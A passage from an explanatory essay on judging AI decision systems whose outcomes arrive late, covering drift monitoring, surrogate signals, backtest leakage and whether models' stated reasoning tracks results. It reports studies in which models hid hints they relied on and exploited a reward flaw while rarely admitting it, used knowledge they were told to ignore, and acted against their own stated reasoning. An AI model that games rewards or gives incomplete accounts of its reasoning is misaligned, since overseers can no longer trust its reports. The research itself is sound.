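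The lender should enter each loan only when its outcome window closes, since defaults show up earlier than repayments. It also has to allow for recessions, which would make the bet pay off even if the AI were blameless. It can do this by pairing each of the AI's loans with a random loan from the underwriters' group in the same period. The lender multiplies its money by 1.1 if only the AI's borrower defaults and by 0.9 if only the underwriters' borrower does. If the two groups are equally risky, the bet breaks even on average, whether or not there is a recession.

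### Estimating how many of an agent's decisions were right

These tests assess a default rate, but an organisation may want to know what share of an AI's decisions were right. Cho and colleagues estimate that share for AI agents that make a series of changes to a system, such as a website, and learn about each change only from noisy measurements. They treat "this decision was right" as a null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test can reject, and estimate the proportion of these hypotheses that are true.

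Let θᵢ be 1 if decision i was right and 0 if it was wrong. Nobody observes θᵢ, but each decision has one e-value that tends to grow if it was wrong and another that tends to grow if it was right. With M decisions, the simplest version of the method can use only the first, eᵢ, to give an upper bound on the share that were right:

(1/M) × Σ max(2 − eᵢ, 0).

Suppose an agent makes ten changes to the lender's rules. Three have an e of 5, which is some evidence that they did harm, and add nothing to the sum. Four have an e of 1, which is no evidence either way, and add 1 each. The other three have an e of 0.5 and add 1.5 each. The sum is 8.5, so the upper bound is 8.5/10, or 85%. Storey's estimator, an older method that uses p-values, would give a useless 140% with comparable settings. The 85% bound is valid only on average over many repetitions, so the paper also constructs confidence sets, which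 contain the true share with a stated probability. The second set of e-values provides lower bounds.

The method has to work when one decision depends on the results of another. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes a good change, sees a false alarm and responds with a harmful fix. A procedure that chooses its bets separately for each possible pattern of right and wrong decisions misses the true number of right decisions 14.5% of the time, more than the 10% allowed. Using the same bets for every pattern reduces this to 4.5%.

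Cho and colleagues tried the method on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model proposed up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a software package for analysing networks. The researchers timed each change on randomly generated networks that the models could not see in advance, stopping when the evidence was strong or after 150 comparisons. They counted a change as a right decision if it cut the running time by at least 5%. By that standard, they estimated that at least about 15% of Opus's changes were right, compared with at most 11% of Haiku's. Cho and colleagues call this a case study rather than a rigorous evaluation, and it covers only one package.

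The lender could use the method on changes to its lending rules, since each affects thousands of loans, but it would learn little about individual approvals. If an approval is right when the borrower's risk of default is below 10%, a single repayment gives an e-value of at most 1.11 in favour of the approval, because a borrower with a 10% risk repays nine times out of ten.

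## What can be measured before the outcomes arrive

A new cohort shows no defaults for about five months, so our lender has no outcomes to test statistically until then. In the meantime, it has to rely on proxy signals, which are earlier measurements that help predict the outcome, such as who is applying or whether new borrowers make their first payments. Every proxy depends on an assumption about how it relates to default, and that assumption can fail without any sign in the lender's records.

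### Checking whether the applicants have changed

Input drift is a change in the kind of cases that arrive. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index (PSI). They sort applicants into bands, by income or risk score for example, and compare each band's share of applicants with its share in an earlier period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the earlier share of band i and aᵢ is its current share. If no share has changed, the PSI is 0.

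Suppose half of the lender's applicants used to have a steady salary and half had an irregular income. The PSI is 0.04 if the split becomes 40% to 60%, and 0.27 if it becomes 25% to 75%. Financial firms commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that this threshold is a rule of thumb with no known error rate.

Using the PSI as a warning assumes that the AI does worse when its applicants change, which may be false. If the AI predicts default equally well for the earlier and later applicants, it will refuse more applicants but make no more mistakes.

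Checking many features also produces false alarms. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a monitor that compared 22 features at each step, using samples of 500 cases. Chance alone set off occasional alerts even before any drift began, and once it began, the alerts did not track its size.

### Why concept drift can leave no trace in the inputs

Concept drift is a change in how cases with the same recorded features turn out. Suppose our lender approves 3,000 borrowers with a 2% risk of default and 3,000 with a 6% risk, and expects 240 defaults. Rents then rise, which raises the second group's risk to 9%. The lender will have 330 defaults, although the application files look the same as before.

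No measure of inputs alone can detect such a change. If X is an applicant's features and Y is the outcome, the proof takes four steps:

1. The distribution of cases is P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). Input drift changes P(X), and concept drift changes P(Y | X).
2. An input monitor is a rule M that takes the features of recent applicants, X₁ to Xₙ, and either raises an alarm or does not.
3. The chance of an alarm is P(M(X₁, …, Xₙ) = alarm), which depends only on the rule and on how the features are distributed.
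4. If P(Y | X) changes while the distribution of features stays the same, the chance of an alarm stays the same too.

A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore also has a 5% chance of raising the alarm after the drift, no matter how severe the drift is, how much data the monitor has, or what rule it uses.

Concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, but the change can be too small to notice. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while no input monitor gave a reliable signal. When labels arrived immediately, a monitor that used outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, the alarm came several steps late. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the monitor raised no alarm before the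 simulation ended.

### Using the model's own confidence

Another proxy is the model's confidence. Suppose an insurer's AI flags 1,000 claims as invalid, 500 with a probability of 90% and 500 with a probability of 70%. If those probabilities are calibrated, 450 + 350 = 800 of the flags should be right, so the estimated precision is 80%. If only 200 of the next 1,000 flags have a probability of 90% and the rest have 70%, the estimate falls to 74%. The insurer gets this estimate before anyone reviews a claim. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, includes a method of this kind called confidence-based performance estimation.

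The method can handle a change in the mix of claims, but it assumes that the probabilities are still calibrated. If a new kind of valid claim resembles the invalid ones, the AI will flag it with the same confidence as before and the estimate will stay at 80%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates typically become too optimistic under concept drift. For our lender, the method would just add up the AI's predicted risks and return the AI's own forecast of 240 defaults.

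The lender could instead compare several models. If two models trained on the same old loans usually disagree on 3% of applicants and now disagree on 9%, the new applicants probably include types that the old loans provide little information about. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built on this principle. In tests on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records, the monitor raised few false alarms when a shift in the data was harmless.

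Comparing models works only if they don't all make the same mistake. If rents rise after the lender trained them, they will all underestimate the risk, and their predictions will still agree. The proof applies here too, because a fixed model calculates its score and confidence from the applicant's features. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* rates disagreement as moderately good at detecting concept drift, but that can be true only if the inputs also change or one of the models was trained on newer outcomes.

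### A test with artificial drift

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* is an April 2026 preprint by Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher. It tests a combination of three proxies: changes in the features, in the model's scores and in the model's uncertainty. The data are 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, made over 182 days.

Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data and altered the next five 30-day periods to simulate three kinds of drift. For input drift, Solozobov added random noise to three features. Mixed drift combined noise with wrong labels for 3% to 30% of the transactions. For concept drift, Solozobov left the features unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%.

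The proxies detected input drift and mixed drift in all five periods, but concept drift in none. This failure was certain with any dataset, because the features had not changed and so every proxy had exactly the same value as it would have had without drift.

The successes are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a detection when the combined score was more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without drift, but a lender has no drift-free copy of each quarter to compare with. The drift was also very large, with a PSI between 12.9 and 15.1 for the altered features, compared with an alert threshold of 0.25.

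The preprint also proposes an evidence score between 0 and 1, which describes how well the available records support a judgement about the model. It is a weighted average of four things: how many decisions have labels, how recent the labels are, how reliable the model is and how closely current cases resemble the old ones. A penalty applies if there are too few labels or the model is too unreliable. Solozobov simulated how the score would decline during waits of 30 to 180 days:

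| Simulated drift | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.510 | 0.418 | 0.325 | 0.040 |
| Input | 0.484 | 0.346 | 0.224 | 0.020 |
| Mixed | 0.466 | 0.290 | 0.160 | 0.013 |
| Concept, with a change in the fraud rate | 0.424 | 0.242 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

These numbers come from formulas that Solozobov chose. For example, the value of old labels decays as exp(−0.02t), where t is their age in days. The score is lower under concept drift because the simulation was built to include the drift, and a lender that did not know about the drift could not calculate the 0.242. On the card transactions themselves, the score calculated from the proxies was 0.294 at day 150 both with and without concept drift. The score calculated with the labels was 0.008 with the drift and 0.167 without it.

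The fraud model was weak even before the drift. Its F1, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, was 0.133 out of 1. Solozobov also says that the study did not validate the step from a score to an action. The preprint treats a score below 0.5 as insufficient, but it does not show that a lender would do better by suspending its AI at that point.

### Training a second model to predict mistakes

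Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, describe a more elaborate proxy called PRODEM. They work at Mastercard, where fraud labels can arrive one to six months after a transaction. PRODEM trains a second, more complex model to predict when the fraud model will be wrong, and uses those predictions to estimate the fraud model's current performance.

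The researchers tested it on nine months of data from a payment network. One dataset had more than 3 million card transactions a month and the other about 5 million card accounts. The fraud model learned from months 1 and 2, and the second model learned from the fraud model's mistakes in month 3. The remaining six months were the test:

| | Transactions | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted mistakes that were real | 66% | 68% |
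| Real mistakes that PRODEM predicted | 64% | 65% |
| Rise in false positives, estimated | 170% | 144% |
| Rise in false positives, actual | 201% | 173% |
| Fall in share of fraud value caught, estimated | 34.1% | 51.3% |
| Fall in share of fraud value caught, actual | 55.6% | 32.4% |

PRODEM raised an alert in the fourth month of the test on both datasets. Four simpler methods, based on drift in the data or the fraud model's confidence, did so in the fifth or sixth. The earlier warning is useful, though the evidence for it is only two alerts.

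The estimates of false positives were fairly close. The estimates of fraud value caught were too high on one dataset and too low on the other, so a bank couldn't correct them with a fixed adjustment. The formula for fraud value caught also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a bank doesn't know until the labels arrive.

The timing would be harder in real use as well. If some labels take six months, those for month 3 may not be complete until month 9, when the test ended. The second model uses the same features as the fraud model, so it can detect when a familiar kind of mistake becomes more common, but not concept drift that leaves the features unchanged.

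### Learning from early payments

Early payments can reveal concept drift because they happen after the decision. If higher rents make borrowers more likely to default, some of them will probably miss a payment in the first three months.

Suppose that in past cohorts of 6,000 loans, 300 borrowers missed an early payment and 120 of them (40%) later defaulted. Of the other 5,700 borrowers, 120 (2.1%) also defaulted. In a new cohort of the same size, 450 borrowers miss an early payment. At the old rates, 180 of them will default, along with about 117 of the other 5,550. The lender can therefore predict about 297 defaults, or 4.9% of the cohort, while the chain-ladder method still has no defaults to project from.

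Economists call this kind of prediction a surrogate index. If S is the early behaviour, the lender uses matured loans to estimate

h(S, X) = P(Y = 1 | S, X),

and then averages h over the new borrowers. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) applies a related method to experiments on an online platform. An AI labels one sample of content, which shows how common the content of interest is at each level of a cheaper model's score. The platform can then reuse those rates in many experiments without labelling new samples.

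The main assumption is that early behaviour still leads to default at the same rate as before. If 55% of borrowers who miss a payment now default, instead of 40%, the estimate of 297 is too low.

Comparing two lending policies requires a further assumption, that the choice of policy affects defaults only through the early behaviour. Suppose the lender makes the first three instalments smaller and the later ones larger. Fewer borrowers miss an early payment, so the index predicts fewer defaults, but the larger later instalments may cause more. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulates this kind of failure. A change lowered the outcome by 0.09 through the early signal and raised it by 0.5 in another way, so its true effect was +0.41. The surrogate index estimated −0.09, which would have led to the wrong choice.

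### Old labels or early signals

When a lender retrains its AI, old labels add bias if the relationship has changed, and early signals add noise. Statisticians write the trade-off as

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

If the default rate has risen from 4% to 5.5%, an estimate from the last matured cohort of loans has a bias of 1.5 percentage points and a standard error of about 0.25, so its mean squared error (squared bias plus squared standard error) is about 2.3. An unbiased estimate from early payments with a standard error of 0.6 points has a mean squared error of 0.36. But if the rate had risen only to 4.3%, the matured loans would give the better estimate, with a mean squared error of 0.15.

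*Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) examines this trade-off at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta's payment systems predict which users will fail to pay for a service or have a transaction reversed, but it can take weeks or months to find out. The researchers trained the models on provisional labels, which they created from signals that appear soon after each transaction. In tests on several of Meta's systems, the reduction in bias outweighed the added noise. On live traffic, the method produced a statistically significant increase in revenue, net of unpaid bills and reversed payments.

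The gain is better evidence than a simulation because it came from live traffic and counted actual losses. But it shows that early signals can help train a model, not that they can be used to evaluate one. If our lender used early payments for both, its AI could learn to favour borrowers who pay the first three instalments and then stop, which would raise its scores even though the lender lost more money.

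The faster the relationship changes, the less old labels can be trusted. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the change takes. At a ratio of 0.25, old labels are safe to use, but at 2, a new relationship has completely replaced the old one before the labels arrive. A lender with a 12-month delay would have a ratio of 2 if the change took six months.

A short wait for labels can be better than no wait or a long one. In a simulation in *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), labels became more accurate with time, but a longer wait left fewer usable cases within a fixed period. The model's avoidable error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero at an intermediate wait, then rose again with longer waits.

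### Replaying old cases

If the lender wants to replace its AI, it can learn something about the new version without waiting a year. It can run old applications through the new version and compare the predictions with outcomes it already has. This is a form of back-testing, and it still has the problem of selective labels.

Replay also requires the data as they stood on the day of the decision. Those can be hard to get for business loans, because companies revise their accounts. The energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model tested on the revised figures would have information that no lender had at the time.

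Language models add another problem, because their training text may include news about how a case ended. A model trained in 2025 may refuse a retailer's 2024 loan application because its training data included reports of the retailer's later bankruptcy. Household loans carry less of this risk because repayment records are private, but the model may still have learned that a large local employer closed.

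*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes leaks through the input data from leaks through what a model has memorised. Cleaning the data does not prevent leaks through memorisation. The survey recommends checking replay results against live performance even when researchers have frozen the documents the model can search.

### How outcomes leak into a test

The choice of cases can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, uses the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which someone could have asked in 2021. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025, on questions that already have answers, can rule out "yes" because that answer could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published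 dataset were about events that had resolved early, and so needed no forecasting.

A lender would make the same mistake by replaying every loan with a settled outcome. Defaults settle sooner than good loans, so nearly all the settled loans from the past few months would be defaults, and an AI that saw the approval dates could exploit this by predicting default for recent loans. Using only matured cohorts avoids the problem.

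Another precaution is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting competitions. Models did much better on questions resolved before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others, although their written reasoning rarely mentioned anything that happened after the date.

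Better scores on the earlier questions are much more likely to come from memory than from those questions being easier. The researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the reported training cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

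*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. The researchers trained two copies of the same model and gave only one of them documents that revealed how past questions had turned out. For the questions with the most documents, that copy's predicted probabilities moved an average of 0.139 towards the true outcome.

Memorised outcomes can make a model's poor strategy look profitable. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) reduced the influence of memorised outcomes on five models that traded five large US stocks in simulations. One model's average return over the period it might have memorised fell by 67.1%, the largest drop among the five. In 2025, which was outside that period, the three larger models' returns hardly changed. Such famous stocks are an extreme case because so much text describes their past prices.

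### Why date filters are not enough

Some AI systems search the web before they decide. During a replay, the search should return only pages from before the decision, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars on those pages show current news. Even correctly dated results can hint at what happened later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about its virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

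*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how later information in retrieved pages affects forecasts. With pages that contained no later information, a model's Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With pages that revealed the outcome or strongly hinted at it, the score improved to 0.108.

Better filters reduce leaks, but even a low leak rate matters when an AI reads many search results. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 results that had passed a filter and found leaks in 137, or 1.37%. If leaks were independent, an AI that read 50 such results would have about a 50% chance of encountering at least one.

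Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to measure how much a leak matters. They split a model's rationale into separate claims and estimate how much each one contributes to the prediction. If φᵢ is the contribution of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 when the claim depends on later information and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|.

If a rationale has three claims that contribute 5, 3 and 2, and only the second depends on later information, its leakage rate is 30%. On 1,942 questions that three models could have seen in training, adding a date-filtered search raised the average rate from 5.2% to 13.1% for one model, from 2.7% to 8.9% for another and from 1.0% to 4.7% for the third. Checking each claim and discarding those that relied on later information lowered the rates to between 0.8% and 1.8%, with little loss of accuracy. But this method can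 find only leaks that appear in the rationale, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that models benefit from later knowledge they never mention.

A safer test uses only cases decided after the model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends the release date because developers' stated training cutoffs can be wrong by a few months. However, newer models have fewer such cases with known outcomes.

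### Scoring now and grading later

The lender can avoid leaked outcomes by running the new version on today's applications, storing its predictions and waiting for the outcomes. Large payment processors commonly run a candidate model alongside the current one this way before letting it make decisions.

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) proposes rules for such provisional scores. Its system, RouteCast, ranks possible strategies for a start-up. Language models suggest strategies and help extract evidence, but a fixed program calculates the ranking from information available at the time. The score is later graded against outcomes but not changed. Those outcomes can lead to a new version of the program, which replaces the old one only if it does better on a separate set of cases.

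The July 2026 paper's only test was a replay using 21 companies that had joined the US start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. Six had good outcomes. RouteCast's AUC was 0.756, but the 95% range of 0.471 to 0.980 includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. An AI judge scored 0.678 without the companies' names and 0.761 with them. Recognising the companies may have helped it, although 21 cases are too few to be sure.

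Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, promised in advance to report whether splitting each strategy into stages improved the ranking. The ranking did not improve; the AUC was 0.144 lower, with a range from 0.471 lower to 0.176 higher. The paper calls the pilot a feasibility test and does not claim the scores are calibrated.

Our lender can apply the same rules to its proxies. At month 3 it would record the 4.9% default rate it estimated from early payments, along with the formula, and leave both unchanged. If the cohort matures with a default rate of 5.5%, the error is 0.6 percentage points. After eight cohorts, the lender could use the errors to check whether early payments had predicted defaults any better than the rate of the last matured cohort.

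## Experiments that compare stated reasoning with results

Our lender's AI writes a rationale for each of its 10,000 decisions a quarter, and staff can read it the same day, long before the outcome is known. If better-argued decisions also turned out better, reading rationales would be a quick way to judge the AI. Researchers have begun to test whether they do, mostly with AI agents that trade shares, because trading produces results within weeks.

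### Good reasons for a bad decision

Suppose the AI approves 1,000 borrowers in one town and gives the rationale "stable income, no missed payments, so low risk" for each. Among earlier borrowers like these, 4% defaulted. A large local employer then lays off staff, and 7% of the new group default. Every borrower had a stable income on the day of the decision and none had missed a payment, so an auditor who compared the rationales with the application files would find no mistake.

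The mistake is in the word "so", which relies on an unstated premise that people with these two features rarely default. The layoffs made that premise less true without changing anything in the files, which is an example of concept drift. With the usual gain of 100 dollars and loss of 900, the lender's average profit on these loans falls from 60 dollars to 30. If the layoffs raised everyone's risk in the same proportion, a borrower whose risk had been 8% would now have a 14% risk, and the lender would go from earning an average of 20 dollars on such a loan to losing an average of 40.

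The lender could require the AI to state the premise as a number, such as "about 4% of borrowers like this default". The lender could then check the premise against the actual default rate, which is hard to do with a phrase like "low risk".

A rationale can also omit what drove the decision. The AI might refuse applicants from one district and cite a short employment history each time, which many of them have. To check, the lender could rerun the same application with a different address. If the decision changes and the rationale still mentions only employment, the address affected the decision and the AI left it out.

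Careful reading can't solve either problem if the reader has only the text. In the layoffs example, the AI wrote the same sentence about all 1,000 borrowers, so no reader could tell from it which borrowers would default, or whether the total would be 40 or 70. A reader who had heard about the layoffs could object, but only by using information from outside the rationale.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

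Researchers look for omissions much as the lender did with the changed address. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

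When the models used a hint in the prompt to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. One kind of hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system, which a reader would particularly want to know. Claude mentioned that hint 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers with high scores. The model exploited the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

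If a lender's AI disclosed what influenced its decisions at the same rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and applicants' addresses changed 100 of those decisions, about 25 of the rationales would mention the address. This estimate is rough, because a hint in a quiz is very different from an address in a loan application, and newer models have replaced both models tested.

The test may also be too pessimistic, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without any reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint took several steps to decode, the models nearly always wrote out those steps. Lending may be closer to the simple case, since an address can sway a prediction without multi-step reasoning. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that more recent models also leave things out of their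 stated reasoning, in this case their knowledge of later events.

Sometimes the stated reasoning does not match the decision. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, ran 17 simulated market scenarios with agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. In 10 of them, the agents reasoned coherently but divided their money in a way that was inconsistent with their reasoning. A reader can catch this fault by comparing the reasoning with the decision.

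### A debate among trading agents

Huang and colleagues also measured whether better reasoning went with better returns. In their main experiments, AI agents with different specialities, such as the wider economy or patterns in share prices, each proposed how to divide money among a set of shares. The agents criticised one another's proposals and revised their own, and the system then settled on one portfolio. The researchers simulated buying it on the first day of a quarter and tracked its value using real historical prices. They used 35 scenarios from between late 2021 and 2025 and ran each six times under different conditions, for 210 runs in all.

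Another model, GPT-5, scored the reasoning. The researchers told it to ignore accuracy and profit and judge only the quality of the argument. It first counted faults, such as contradictions and unanswered criticisms, then gave a mark between 0 and 1 on each of four criteria. The overall score is the average of the four marks. The table also shows how the marks changed when the researchers gave the agents more structured prompts, which required them to number their claims, cite evidence for each one and link every holding to a claim.

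| Criterion | What the grader checked | Basic prompts | Structured prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical validity | Conclusions follow, without contradictions | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Evidential support | Claims cite evidence that supports them | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Alternative consideration | The agent answers criticism and considers other explanations | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Causal alignment | Claims about causes rest on more than a correlation | 0.70 | 0.87 |

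Across the 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of only 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio (a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility) and 0.03 with total return. When the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same scenario, an improvement in reasoning did not predict an improvement in either measure (correlations of −0.02 and 0.01).

Structured prompts raised the average reasoning score from 0.72 to 0.84, but did not consistently raise returns. In a comparison over 35 scenarios, three agents with basic prompts earned an average of 4.16% a quarter, and three with the most structured prompts earned 4.08%. Agents with an intermediate version earned 4.63%. The most structured prompts did reduce the average largest fall in a portfolio's value from 9.6% to 8.3%, partly because the agents kept 17% of their money in cash instead of 8%.

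The higher score is not strong evidence of better reasoning, because the structured prompts asked for many of the things the grader was told to look for. Huang and colleagues also note that some cautious choices, such as holding cash, are easy to defend but don't earn the best returns for their risk. Similarly, a lender's AI could refuse more applicants and give a respectable reason for each refusal, and nobody would see the repayments the lender missed.

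Other tests in the study changed returns and reasoning separately. In one, two agents had to redo their revisions if their portfolios had become too similar, and could then change the portfolios by no more than 10%. The average Sharpe ratio rose by 0.14, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.27, while the reasoning score barely changed. In another, agents with weak causal reasoning had to try again. Their causal reasoning improved, but the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.09, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The gain in the first test may also have been due to chance, since it largely disappeared when the researchers added a third agent.

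The debates are still not a good way to invest. Over 455 runs, their portfolios beat an equal split among the available shares only 33% of the time.

### Whether noisy returns could hide a real link

A correlation near zero can mean there is no link, or that the data are too noisy to show one. If the 210 runs were independent, the 95% range around the correlation of 0.07 would be about −0.06 to 0.21. But the six runs of each scenario faced the same market, so they shared the same luck. If the repeats added no information, the range would be about −0.27 to 0.40, which is wide enough to include a useful link.

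The reasoning scores also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.023 and a minimum of 0.73, while the Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1.65. The experiment therefore mostly compared reasoning that GPT-5 rated as good with reasoning it rated as slightly better. Similarly, a lender that approved only people with excellent credit scores might find that the scores hardly predicted default, but it shouldn't ignore them for that reason.

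Comparing runs on the same scenario is more informative because it removes much of the effect of market luck. The published figures imply that a rise of 0.12 in the reasoning score, the size of the gain from structured prompts, would be associated with a change in the Sharpe ratio of between about −0.31 and +0.26. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.54, so a very large benefit is unlikely, but a worthwhile one is possible.

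Even that range is probably too narrow. It assumes that the effect is the same for small and large improvements and that the scores are free of error. Two runs on the same scenario differed in score about as much as two runs picked at random, so much of the variation may have been chance, either in what the agents wrote or in how GPT-5 graded it. Random errors in a score pull its correlations towards zero.

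A link between reasoning and results may also be unusually hard to find in markets. Share prices already reflect most public information, as Huang and colleagues point out, so an agent gains little by reasoning well about it. A lender may gain more by reasoning well about a loan applicant's file, which is not public. The models may also have memorized during training which shares did well, in which case a run could succeed regardless of its reasoning.

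The study is therefore good evidence that a reasoning score can rise a lot without a matching rise in returns, but much weaker evidence that the quality of reasoning doesn't matter.

### Whether reasoning models trade better

Trading benchmarks test a related question, whether models trained to reason at length make better decisions. In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave each of 13 models $100,000 in simulated money to trade 20 large US shares over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. They chose this period because it came after the training data of most major models. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) ensured that no model could remember the outcomes from training by having 21 models trade on live prices and news for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The models traded 15 US shares and bet on 10 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market.

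The closest comparisons are between models from the same developer:

| Benchmark | Models | Return without long reasoning | Return with long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, shares | Qwen3-235B, two versions | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, shares | Qwen3-235B, two versions | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, shares | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, Polymarket | Qwen3-235B, two versions | −54.2% | −57.6% |
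| Yu and colleagues, Polymarket | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 | −4.7% | −13.2% |

The reasoning models did worse in four of the five rows, but four of the five cover the same 50 days. Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no advantage in trading, though their results are more mixed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the second-highest return on shares, at 6.0%, but lost 54.8% on Polymarket.

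General ability didn't predict returns any better. LMArena scores, which are based on people's votes on models' answers, had a rank correlation of 0.054 with returns on shares and −0.38 with returns on Polymarket. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval for the Polymarket correlation is roughly −0.70 to 0.06, so the tendency of higher-scoring models to earn less there could be due to chance.

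Rankings also changed with the market. In the *STOCKBENCH* tests, GPT-OSS-120B came last while prices were falling between January and April 2025, and first while they were rising between May and August. In the first period, every model did worse than simply holding the shares, and in the second, every model did better. The paper's abstract says that most models struggle to beat this strategy, but in the main test 8 of the 13 earned more than the 0.4% it returned, and all 13 had smaller losses at their worst point than it did.

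The benchmarks also show why it helps to test what information a model uses rather than rely on the model's own account. Yu and colleagues had another AI label the agents' daily reasoning, and found that the agents cited news more often than past prices or their own holdings. They then calculated how returns would have changed if the agents' decisions had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, delay lowered returns by about two percentage points, which suggests that up-to-date information helped. On shares, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03 points.

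In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues removed the news. Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at −1.2%. Kimi-K2's drop may have been due to chance, because its returns across identical runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. An agent that often mentions the news may therefore benefit little from it.

### What AI judges reward

Nobody at our lender has time to read 10,000 rationales a quarter, so the lender might have an AI judge read them. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined how such judges behave when returns are not yet known. Four models wrote rationales for 1,000 simulated cryptocurrency trading decisions, each based on an hour of prices. Three AI judges then scored the rationales from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as the size of the trade and awareness of the portfolio's limits.

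The researchers mixed in 100 rationales designed to mislead the judges. Fifty were long, confident and wrong. The other 50 were correct but short, with at most 60 words, at least three facts from the data and no hedging. Ordinary rationales scored 4.35 on average, the wrong ones 1.44 and the short correct ones 1.54.

The judges gave the confident, wrong rationales a low score, which is encouraging because it shows that they did not simply reward length and confidence. But they gave correct rationales almost the same score. A lender that relied on these judges could restrict a good AI because its rationales were brief, or encourage it to write longer ones without improving its decisions.

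Length alone can't explain the penalty. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used fewer than 60 words in 84% of its ordinary rationales, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5, yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009. The judges may have disliked the lack of hedging, or expected a rationale to discuss every criterion. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate a preference for a certain style from one for complete coverage.

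The wording of the criteria also affected the scores. The judges' agreement was 0.72 overall but only 0.20 on awareness of limits, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers rewrote that criterion so that a top mark required explicit arithmetic on cash, holdings and borrowing. When GPT-5.5 rescored the unchanged rationales for 120 of the decisions, the average mark on this criterion fell by 0.42 and Qwen replaced Claude in first place.

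The study covers only cryptocurrencies and does not compare the scores with later returns. It therefore shows that judges can misread an argument, but not how much money trades based on their preferred rationales would have made.

### When every change is called an improvement

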